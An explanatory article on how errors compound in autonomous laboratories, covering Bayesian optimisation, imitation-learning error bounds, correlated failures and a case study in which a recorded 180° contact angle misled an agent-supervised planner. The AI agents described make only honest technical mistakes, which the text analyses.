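# Error cascades in autonomous laboratories under unfamiliar conditions, and the safeguards that contain them

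## How an autonomous laboratory decides, and what counts as unfamiliar

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Most researchers call it a self-driving laboratory. Automation alone is not enough, since a high-throughput laboratory can run thousands of experiments by machine from a list that somebody wrote in advance. According to Canty, Bennett and colleagues in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, the difference is largely that an autonomous laboratory chooses its experiments based on earlier ones and can adapt its methods as it goes. A series of such experiments towards one stated goal is a campaign, and the component that picks the next experiment is the planner.

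Because the planner bases each choice on earlier results, a campaign can reach its goal in far fewer experiments than testing every combination would take. This also means that a wrong result, once it enters the planner's record, affects later choices.

### Once round the loop

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small but complete autonomous laboratory, in which a robot mixes food colouring to match a target liquid. The match is judged by how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. The planner chooses volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water, which must add up to 250 microlitres. Software prepares the experiment by turning those volumes into robot instructions. The robot runs it by pipetting and mixing the liquids in one small well of a plastic plate, and an optical instrument measures the absorbance. A program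 interprets the reading as a distance from the target, and the planner updates its record and chooses again. Each turn takes about four and a half minutes. A campaign of 48 turns lasts four hours, and nobody touches the equipment during that time.

In the dye robot only the planner learns, but larger laboratories have learned components at other steps too. Language models can handle preparation. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems that turn a scientist's plain-language request into code for a pipetting robot, which then executes whatever code it receives. During the run, image-recognition models can watch the pipette through a camera. Measurement depends mostly on ordinary instruments and their calibration, but interpretation often requires a learned model. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes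 that observations are rarely a single number. They come as curves, microscope images or scattering patterns, which a model may have to reduce to something the planner can use, as happens with X-ray patterns at A-Lab, a laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Updating means refitting a statistical model or, where the planner is a language model, adding the new result to the text it works from.

### Two ways of choosing the next experiment

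Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used method of choosing the next experiment, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025). A surrogate model predicts the results of untried experiments and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and uncertainty into one score for each candidate experiment, and the planner runs the candidate with the highest score.

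The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) explains it for materials scientists. Before the first experiment, many curves relating, say, furnace temperature to crystal quality are plausible. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it improbable. The method assumes that nearby conditions give similar results, and a setting called the length scale determines how close conditions must be to count as nearby. The remaining curves agree near measured points and differ more farther away, so the uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

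A common scoring rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate's result would beat the best so far. The average is taken over the surrogate's predicted distribution of results, and any shortfall counts as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. One candidate has a predicted yield of 72% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another has a predicted yield of 65% with a standard deviation of 12. The expected improvement is about 2.0 points for the first and 2.7 for the second, so the planner runs the second, which will probably yield less than 70% but could yield much more. The rule balances exploiting a promising region against exploring an uncertain one.

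The uncertainty in this calculation comes from the surrogate's own assumptions. A textbook surrogate has no term for time, so if a lamp dims halfway through a campaign, the drop in signal can only enter the model as noise or as a property of whatever the laboratory was testing that day. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list equipment drift, failed syntheses and missing measurements among the ways real campaigns depart from the textbook setting.

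An agent, meaning a language model that plans, calls tools and acts over many steps, can do the planner's job without a fixed surrogate or scoring rule. Qin and colleagues ran both kinds of planner on the same robot. Their Bayesian optimiser started from 12 random mixtures and chose the next 36. It matched two of three target colours, after 21 and 34 experiments, and missed the third after settling into a narrow range of reds. Their agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, received only unlabelled inputs and outputs, so it could not draw on knowledge of colour. It began each campaign by testing an equal mixture of the four liquids and then each liquid alone. It wrote its own code to fit straight lines and saturation curves, and changed the models it fitted during the campaign. It never used Bayesian optimisation, although the software was available, and it matched all three targets, after 10, 23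 and 11 experiments.

One campaign per target and planner is weak evidence that agents choose better. It is easier to compare how agents and Bayesian optimisers can go wrong. A Bayesian optimiser gives a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, which anybody can check against results. An agent's reasons for a choice are in a long conversation that also contains its earlier inferences, right or wrong. The dye agent concluded that its best mixture differed from the target only because of measurement noise. It then spent many of its remaining runs on near-copies of that mixture, in effect relying on chance measurement error for a better result.

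### A campaign of 36,000 recipes

The dye robot tests one mixture at a time, but the largest published campaigns work at a much larger scale. OpenAI connected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Ginkgo Bioworks' remotely operated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery instead of in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports testing more than 36,000 reaction compositions on 580 plates over six rounds, and reducing the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

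*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5, robots and people divided the work. GPT-5 designed whole plates, each with 78 recipes in four copies, and had no experimental data for the first round. A validation program rejected designs that the equipment could not execute, and so many failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's robots ran the plates and returned the yields, which GPT-5 analysed before designing the next batch. People wrote the instrument protocols, loaded the reagents, and reformulated several stock solutions after early copies of the same recipe gave widely differing yields. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, down from $698.

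Smith and colleagues report fundamental design flaws in only two of 480 plates. This is a minimum, because it counts only the flaws people discovered after the plates had run. The rate is still low for a planner working at a scale where nobody reads every design closely. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one reaction system.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar condition

Conditions are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when they differ from those used to train or fit a model. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested a surrogate model that predicts droplet size in microfluidic devices, which push liquids through very narrow channels. Its average error was 5.3% on rows of its source table withheld from training, and 11.0% on 64 results from other publications. A laboratory could perhaps tolerate that increase, but the uncertainty estimates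 degraded more. Intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time did so for 91% of the withheld rows but only 55% of the outside results, so a planner relying on them would have been overconfident where the model was least accurate.

"Unfamiliar" covers at least four situations, and they call for different responses.

A changed instrument gives a different reading for the same sample, or a different motion for the same command. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the examples of gripper pads wearing, camera mounts shifting and motors heating up. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, whereas retraining the model on every deviation could teach it to compensate for a deteriorating machine. Changes in an instrument are not always obvious. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an incubator whose sensors have drifted, so that it keeps reporting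 the set temperature while the chamber is at a different one.

The environment can change while the instrument still works properly, as when reagents age, deliveries differ or the room warms up. In the Ginkgo campaign, reactions meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes incubated for up to 30 because the facility was busy. The team gave GPT-5 protein yields from the first round but actual incubation times only from the fourth. Until then, any effect of a long incubation would have looked like an effect of the recipe.

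A sample or reaction can also lie outside the training data while everything else is in order. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) gives a clear example involving formation energy, which indicates how stable a compound is relative to its elements. A standard neural network for crystals was trained on compounds with formation energies from −1.7 to 0.1 electronvolts per atom. For compounds outside that range, its predictions clustered near the training values, so an exceptional material would have looked ordinary.

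The remaining case is a request outside the operating envelope, the stated set of conditions within which the system may act (standards call it an operational design domain). The model's predictions may be good, but its design requires the equipment to operate outside those conditions. When the OpenAI team offered GPT-5 new reagents, it included so many that its design called for a negative volume of water, as OpenAI's Joy Jiao recalled in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo's staff noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. Smith and colleagues describe what is probably the same episode. The design cut into the 2 microlitres reserved for a required buffer, the total exceeded the 20-microlitre limit, and the validation program accepted the design because it did not yet have a rule against this,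 which they later added.

How easily a model recovers from a shift depends on the kind of shift. Zhang replayed six public data tables, treating each withheld group of results as an unfamiliar setting, and counted how often 20 fresh measurements brought the model's error back to within 1.25 times its development level. The model recovered in 90% of cases for new laboratories but only 40% for new devices. For new chemistries the figure was 94%, or 27% under a stricter reading of Zhang's own protocol, so they could be the easiest of the three shifts or the hardest. The data covered only droplets and liposomes (small fat-walled particles), and the method was not tested on a working instrument.

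A dimming lamp, a stale reagent and a new compound can each produce the same unexpected reading, and the planner may be unable to distinguish between them. An observation that departs from what was expected is called an anomaly, and it may be a real discovery.

A laboratory can try to prevent instrument drift and impossible requests, but it cannot avoid unfamiliar samples, because it is built to find new ones. Segal and Netanyahu (2025) observe in *Known Unknowns* that discovering high-performance materials means finding property values outside the known distribution. A planner confined to its training range could refine existing materials but would rarely find anything else. Expected improvement also favours unfamiliar regions, because it increases with uncertainty, which is greatest where nobody has measured. Many laboratories estimate a slow measurement from a quick one that correlates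 with it, but Canty and colleagues warn that these proxies can work poorly in campaigns that extrapolate, because the correlation has to be continually updated with new data.

### Error cascades and the harm they do

An error cascade is a sequence in which one error makes later errors more likely or more harmful. Setty and colleagues describe the typical form in an autonomous laboratory, where a run fails without an error message and the corrupted data compounds through later model updates and experimental suggestions. Language-model agents show a similar pattern. An unrelated study with the same name, *Aegis* (2025), examined 142 failed agent runs and classified each by its first unsuccessful subtask, because an early mistake such as retrieving the wrong data can make every later step incorrect. Failures are easier to contain when they are reported. Yang and colleagues note that a device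 that reports a fault blocks the runs behind it, while calibration drift and contamination accumulate across many runs before anybody notices.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, distinguishes three routes to failure. First, the planner can specify the wrong reaction conditions or order of steps, and the robot carries out the instruction because it is well formed. Second, a faulty sensor can misreport the state of the laboratory, leading even a faultless planner to wrong conclusions. Third, communication or timing can fail in systems spread over several machines. Yang and colleagues describe this third route in detail. When a command times out, the controlling script may be unable to determine whether the instrument executed all of it, part of it or none, and a retry could then add a reagent twice. Even "incubate for 24 hours" is ambiguous, because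 the 24 hours could start at the command or once the chamber has stabilised, which for some incubators takes at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature.

A single fault can spread in more than one way. If a temperature probe reads ten degrees low, the software records the reactor as cooler than it is, the planner calls for more heat, and the heater supplies it.

The mildest outcome is a wasted run. In the second flawed plate of the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well ended up with only glucose and ribose and made no protein, so the failure was obvious.

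False conclusions are harder to catch, because the run yields a believable number. Setty and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for a control that should contain no DNA. The code is valid and the robot reports success, but the control is contaminated, which makes every comparison that depends on it unreliable. In a closed loop, the planner then bases later experiments on the result.

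Errors can also cause damage or injury. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false sentence, which is merely undesirable, with a wrong command to a physical laboratory, which can break equipment or create a hazard. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) describes possible accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. The dye robot carries almost no such risk, which is partly why its builders chose the task. Reactive chemistry is riskier because a reaction can run away, producing heat faster than the vessel can shed it. A trained chemist recognises the first signs and steps in. Where no chemist is present, *Safe-SDL* argues, the designers have to build that recognition into the system beforehand.

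## How small errors grow over a sequence of decisions

The simplest estimate of how often a long protocol succeeds assumes that steps fail independently and multiplies their success rates. If every step works 99% of the time, a 50-step protocol works 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or 60.5%. If checks catch nine errors in ten and the laboratory corrects them immediately, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1% and the protocol succeeds 95% of the time.

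Small differences in reliability matter over a sequence of decisions. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for automating clinical workflows, reports that calls between components succeeded 97.08% of the time. At that rate, five calls in a row would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%. The paper notes that the true figures could be better or worse, because failures often share a cause and because retries and human intervention fix some of them.

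Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version of this model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long, and each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides that length by ten. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

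In 2026, Ord changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length are not enough to establish this. Hard tasks tend to fail early, so the tasks still running are increasingly the easy ones, and the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Zhao used such runs in data from the evaluation organisation METR and, under assumptions the data cannot verify, found evidence against a falling rate for five leading models in one data release. In a second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times for the tasks. A laboratory that pools results from many protocols could misread its own failure rate in the same way.

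### One mistake that leads to the next

The product covers a run only up to the first uncorrected error. In a real run, the later steps usually still happen, under conditions the error has changed. The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the learner fits a model that predicts the expert's action in each recorded situation. Language models begin their training in much the same way, by predicting the next word of human text.

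Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation learning breaks an assumption of ordinary machine learning, because the learner's actions influence the situations it meets next. The learner trains on recordings of an expert, which cover only the situations the expert reached, so one mistake can take it into an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another.

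Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations the expert would have reached. In a run of T steps, the first mistake falls on step t with probability at most ε. In the worst case the learner never recovers, so all T − t + 1 steps from t onward are bad. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over every t gives an upper bound of εT(T + 1)/2 on the expected number of bad steps, which is of order εT². If the learner instead recovers immediately after each mistake, the expected number is only εT.

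With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step and T = 100 steps, a learner that never recovers from a mistake makes about 5 bad steps per run on average, and one that recovers makes 0.1. Both learners make no mistakes in about 90% of runs, so the difference comes entirely from the other 10%, where the first learner goes wrong for about half the run. Counting only flawless runs would therefore rate the two learners as equally good.

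The quadratic growth can also occur under less pessimistic assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner takes its own previous output as input, and a second error can cancel the first. For the same ε and T, the formula for that problem gives 4.7 mistakes.

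### Learning to recover

Most tasks lie between these extremes, and Ross and colleagues describe the range with one number, u, the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner replaces the expert one step at a time until it controls the whole run, each replacement adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, so T replacements add at most uTε. When u is 1 this is εT, and when u is as large as T it is εT² again. A robot that fails to pick up a pipette tip can try again, so u is small. If it adds the stopping reagent before the reaction has started, every later step is wasted and u is close to the number of steps left.

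In this second result, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and a learner trained only on expert recordings may do badly there. Recovery has to be possible, and the learner has to know how to do it.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on expert recordings and then runs the task itself. An expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, including those that followed mistakes. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learners has a cost within about uTε of the expert's, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the situations collected. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

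Mistakes in a video game do no damage, and the experts there could label as many situations as the method required. In a laboratory, the learner would have to spoil real samples to reach the situations it needs to learn from, and a chemist would have to label those situations. *LabRobFail* (2026) observes that current laboratory agents have learned largely from successful runs, the condition under which Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound applies. It therefore generates robotic failures in simulation. This avoids spoiling real samples, but the simulation has to include the failures that matter.

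### When length stops mattering, and when it matters more

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the quadratic bound, which had looked like a basic weakness of behaviour cloning for more than a decade, came from how earlier work measured and trained the learner. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound on the learner's shortfall then does not explicitly depend on the length of the run. The shortfall is at most of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations.

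The argument depends on the first disagreement between the learner and the expert. Both face identical situations until then, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Expert demonstrations are therefore enough to bound this chance. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R, whatever follows. If each step earns its own reward, R grows with the run length T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

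Two conditions do most to keep errors from growing as a task gets longer. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and it must reuse the same parameters from step to step, so that a longer task is not more complicated to learn. Foster and colleagues found no significant growth in error with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. They did find it in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

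The first condition, that some available policy matches the expert, can easily fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that error then grows with sequence length again for any training method that adds up losses step by step. A different method avoids this growth but is computationally impractical. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulated walking tasks, where the expert knew the full state of the body and the learner had only recent observations. As runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the learner's shortfall grew strongly with behaviour cloning and more weakly with DAgger. Many laboratories probably resemble this case, since a chemist may act on a colour or smell that the planner has no sensor to detect.

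All these results count discrete mistakes. A robot almost never sets a volume or temperature exactly right, so whether a small deviation shrinks or grows matters more than whether one occurs. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of ε. After 100 steps the total is just under 10ε if L is 0.9, 100ε if L is 1, and about 2,600ε if L is 1.05. For a learned model that takes its own predictions as input, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form after T steps when L is above 1, roughly εLᵀ/(L − 1), so a planner that simulates many steps ahead with such a model has this problem before any robot moves.

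Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a physical system that damps disturbances. In the problems they constructed, disturbances die away both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic learner can grow as fast as 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the actions that steady one destabilise the other. A learner that copies the expert without knowing which system it is in can therefore make a stable system unstable. If the system may be unstable to begin with, as with a reaction that can run away, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

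This error growth is a worst case, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and a second one, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before it observes again. The second remedy relies on the physical system to dampen small errors between observations.

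In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in simulations of twelve manipulation tasks and followed the deviation. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly grew for between 3% and 31% of starting points, depending on the task and the source of the recordings, and clearly shrank for at most 6%. Over the first eight steps, it grew for between 40% and 85%. Errors typically rose quickly and then levelled off. Letting the robot replan at every step often removed the clear growth but rarely made the error shrink. The exponential formula therefore probably overstates how much a robot arm's errors grow over a long run, but it is probably also too optimistic to assume that the robot will correct an error the next time it observes the scene.

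### What a laboratory changes

The imitation theorems assume an expert whose action counts as correct. No such expert exists for a material that nobody has made, so ε has no agreed value. The theorems still describe how errors spread, but their numerical guarantees do not apply to a planner searching for something new. Several other assumptions also fail.

Suppose a campaign includes 50 weighings, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 40% of campaigns contain at least one, usually only one. If the errors all come from a balance that drifts in 1% of campaigns, every weighing in those campaigns is wrong and the other 99% of campaigns have no errors. The average number of errors is the same, but in the second case the bad readings agree with each other, so none stands out. Ageing reagents and a warming room can also affect many measurements at once.

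Repeating a measurement helps less when the errors are correlated than when they are independent. If the errors of any two readings have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n readings is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single reading. With ρ = 0.2, averaging four readings reduces the error to 63% of that of a single reading, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Averaging more readings cannot reduce it below about 45%.

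Checks have the same weakness. In the 50-step protocol, a second check that independently caught nine-tenths of what the first one missed would raise the success rate from 95% to 99.5%, but one with the same blind spots would add nothing. Language models used as checkers could easily share blind spots. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. A stronger checker may therefore be less independent of the planner.

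Like an autonomous laboratory, DAgger trains on situations that the learner reached by itself, but an expert labels them. In an autonomous laboratory the label is an instrument reading, and the planner uses it to decide where to measure next. This produces a bias even when each reading is unbiased. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which the true value of an option is zero and single readings have a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two readings, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero, because ten more readings can correct a high early average better than one more can correct a low one. This is called the hot stove effect, and Bayesian learning does not entirely remove it. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are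 right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic if they sample promising options more.

In the extreme case, an option gets only one trial. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a study of software that improves itself by trial and error, derives the chance of permanently losing a good option as Φ((ω − Δ)/σ)(1 − ρ). Δ is the option's true advantage over the current best, σ is the noise in the comparison, and ω is how much luck has inflated the current best's score. ρ is the chance of a second trial after a rejection, and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If a recipe is truly 2 points better, the noise is 4 points and there are no second trials, the laboratory loses the recipe 31% of the time. If luck has also inflated the current best's score by 2 points, as often happens with the highest of many noisy results, the loss rate is 50%.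 Retesting one in five rejected recipes lowers that to 40%. A blocked pipette can also cause a good recipe to be lost when the software records the failed run as a poor result, as *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns.

When u is small, an expert who took over after a mistake could soon correct it. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as mixing the wrong reagents or using up the last few milligrams of a scarce compound. For these, u is close to the length of the remaining protocol, and it can be larger if later campaigns needed the same stock. People in the lab used to keep u small without planning to. Yang and colleagues note that failures a person might have noticed and fixed on the spot can instead propagate through the queue of experiments. The theorems also assume a maximum cost of 1 per step, which can cover a wasted well but not a fire.

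Halving u lowers the bound uTε as much as halving ε does, and it may be easier. For example, a laboratory that sets aside half of a scarce sample before an irreversible step can repeat the step if the planner is wrong, even though the planner is no more accurate than before.

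## When a failed measurement misleads the planner

A planner that uses Bayesian optimisation needs a result from every experiment. When an instrument fails to produce one, the software has to record a substitute, and a bad choice can mislead the planner more than an inaccurate reading would. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in enough detail to trace such an error from its origin to its repair.

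In the La Agente Óptima system, language models set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation, but the optimiser chooses most experiments. A coordinating agent interprets the scientist's request. A second agent, the specialist, writes an ordinary Python program that repeatedly fetches a suggestion from the optimiser, sends it to the laboratory and submits the result. The coordinating agent steps in when a result needs interpreting or the campaign has to change. This division keeps the routine work consistent, but a mistake in the program recurs whenever the same situation does.

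The laboratory in this campaign was RAISE, which measures how liquids wet a surface. Nazeri, Mei and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAISE* that a pipetting robot mixes a formulation and places droplets on a stage in front of a flat lamp, and a camera photographs them from the side. Software finds the boundary between the bright background and the dark droplet, fits a curve to it and calculates the contact angle, the angle at which the droplet's edge meets the surface. A low angle means the liquid spreads, and 180° would mean a perfect bead that does not wet the surface at all. RAISE takes about one measurement a minute. The measurements depend heavily on lighting, and RAISE's builders replaced an earlier, dimmer lamp because it often left the droplet's outline too unclear to give a reliable angle.

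### Three false readings of 180°

The operator asked Óptima for a mixture of water, ethanol and sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS, a detergent) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. The search covered 0 to 60% ethanol and 0 to 1% SDS, and the operator approved experiments in small batches. Óptima's initial literature search indicated that the contact angle of SDS in water levels off at about 70° to 72° and that ethanol lowers it further. The two starting mixtures Óptima chose measured 71.4° and 72.7°. The optimiser's first two suggestions brought the best result to 70.3°, with 1% SDS and no ethanol.

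The operator then approved ten more experiments. One of the optimiser's suggestions was 60% ethanol. With two stock solutions, the robot could guarantee at most half the concentration of each, or about 50% ethanol, but the operator's brief had not mentioned this limit. RAISE rejected the 60% mixture as infeasible, and the program recorded a contact angle of 180°, the worst possible value. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°. Óptima's literature search had pointed towards more ethanol, but the optimiser used only the recorded numbers, in which the mixture with the most ethanol had the worst result.

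After this batch, the operator told Óptima about the limit. The specialist lowered the upper bound to 50% and started a second campaign from the 13 valid readings, leaving out the false one. Within two experiments, the optimiser had moved to higher ethanol concentrations and found 68.6° at 32%. This is the best evidence that the false value had been hindering the search, although the bound changed at the same time and there was no control run.

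The first repair deleted the false reading but left in place the rule that had produced it. During the next five experiments, RAISE returned no value for two feasible mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best result so far. The lamp had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, and the image software could not fully correct for this when it looked for the droplet's outline. Each time, RAISE returned the message "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment", but the program again recorded 180°.

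When Óptima reviewed the results, it identified the recording rule as the problem and concluded that a failed measurement should count as missing data. It proposed a third campaign that would start from the 18 valid readings of the first two, so nobody had to repeat an experiment. If a measurement failed, the new program would retry the same mixture up to twice and then drop it without giving the optimiser a value. The operator approved the change. The next five experiments all succeeded without needing the retry rule, and the best angle fell to 68.1°. With time for only one more measurement, Óptima chose the mixture itself, using the maximum 50% ethanol and 0.75% SDS, and it measured 67.8°. The campaign ended without reaching the target.

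Óptima had found the fault in the program, but only the experimentalist knew about the lamp, and nobody told the agent during the campaign. The false readings were no longer in the optimiser's record when the agent made its last decision, but it still chose 0.75% SDS partly to avoid the high-SDS region where the two measurements had failed. The lamp was the main cause of those failures. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to camera images and equipment status to judge whether an unexpected result comes from the formulation or from its surroundings.

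Their summary credits the repair with lowering the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, but the best result was already 68.6° before Óptima diagnosed the recording rule. The later improvement is smaller than the instrument's scatter, since three readings of one mixture (0.6% SDS, no ethanol) differed by up to 2.2°. The campaign therefore shows how a false value can misdirect a search more clearly than it shows how much the repair gained. Óptima also judged that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients. Because this judgment rested on a single reading at the edge of the search space, Óptima recommended repeating the best mixture before drawing a chemical conclusion.

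The same system handled failures better in a purely computational search for cobalt catalysts. Eight of the 14 evaluations failed. Óptima traced most of these failures to calculations that had not converged, and did not treat them as evidence about the catalysts. The specialist writes a new program for each task, so its treatment of failures can change between campaigns. Before the RAISE campaign, it tested whether its program could fetch a suggestion, measure it and submit the result. That test covered only successful measurements. A simulated failure would have exposed the 180° rule before it did any harm.

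### Why one false value spreads

A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate model, predicts the result of an untried experiment x as

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m).

Here y is the list of results so far, and m is the prior mean, the value the model predicts before it has any data. The list k(x) holds the covariance between the result at x and the result at each tested point, and this covariance is larger for points closer to x. K is the table of covariances between the results at each pair of tested points, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

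The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and that mean. For given model settings, the weights depend only on which conditions were tested, so a reading that is wrong by 100° shifts the prediction ten times as far as one that is wrong by 10°. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) prove that a single sufficiently large error can move the prediction arbitrarily far from the truth.

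Suppose the surrogate has one observation, treats it as noise-free, and has a prior mean of 70°. Let the correlation between two mixtures fall with the difference d in their ethanol content as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with a length scale ℓ of 10 percentage points. A false reading of 180° is 110° above the prior mean. It raises the prediction by about 97° for a mixture 5 points away and by about 15° for one 20 points away. The valid readings in the RAISE campaign differed by only a few degrees, so even a 15° error would be enough to make a good region look unpromising.

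In this illustration, the false reading has almost no effect on the prediction 40 points away, but the real optimiser moved at least that far away from the 60% mixture. Its surrogate probably used a longer length scale. With a length scale of 30 points, the same false reading would raise the prediction 40 points away by about 45°. These figures only show the mechanism, because the actual campaign used a different correlation function and also had valid readings that offset the false one.

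The surrogate's uncertainty makes the problem worse. Its formula is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where σ²(x) is the variance of the prediction and k(x, x) is the variance before any data. The results y do not appear in it. With the model's settings held fixed, a false reading lowers the uncertainty around it exactly as a true one would. The planner then has two reasons to stay away, a bad prediction and little apparent uncertainty, and staying away prevents it from collecting the readings that would correct the mistake. The hot stove effect described earlier works in the same way.

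Most programs also re-estimate settings such as the length scale and the noise from the data, so a false value can distort those too. Suwandi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with q-Exponential Surrogates* that a single corrupted observation can also inflate the surrogate's uncertainty. Some optimisers divide all results by their standard deviation before fitting, so one false reading can shrink the real differences between the others. For 13 readings close to 72° and one of 180°, the standard deviation is about 28°, so a real difference of 4° between two mixtures becomes about 0.14 standard deviations, which the surrogate could easily mistake for noise.

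### What to record when an experiment fails

Recording a bad score for a failure is common, and it is the default in the open-source planning library Atlas, according to its guide *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*. This makes some sense when the recipe caused the failure, since the planner should try something else, but it is hard to choose how bad the score should be. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) proposes a milder version called floor padding, which uses the worst result observed so far instead of a constant that has to be tuned. On RAISE, this would probably have meant a value near 73° instead of 180°.

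*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares floor padding with other strategies on simulated problems in which some experiments fail for reasons the planner has to discover. In one set of tests, each strategy ran 100 times on each of four two-variable problems, with 100 experiments per run. The table gives the range across the four problems. The rank orders 11 strategies by their total shortfall from the best possible result, with 1 the best.

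| Treatment of failures | Experiments that failed | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Record the worst value so far | 3–9% | 5.9–7.5 |
| Ignore the failure | 63–94% | 6.6–9.7 |
| Exclude candidates with an estimated chance of success of 50% or less | 9–50% | 4.1–5.0 |
| Choose experiments at random | 28–56% | 8.2–9.2 |

Floor padding avoided failures well but often found worse results, especially when the optimum was near a region where experiments failed. The penalty then also affected the good region, as it did on RAISE.

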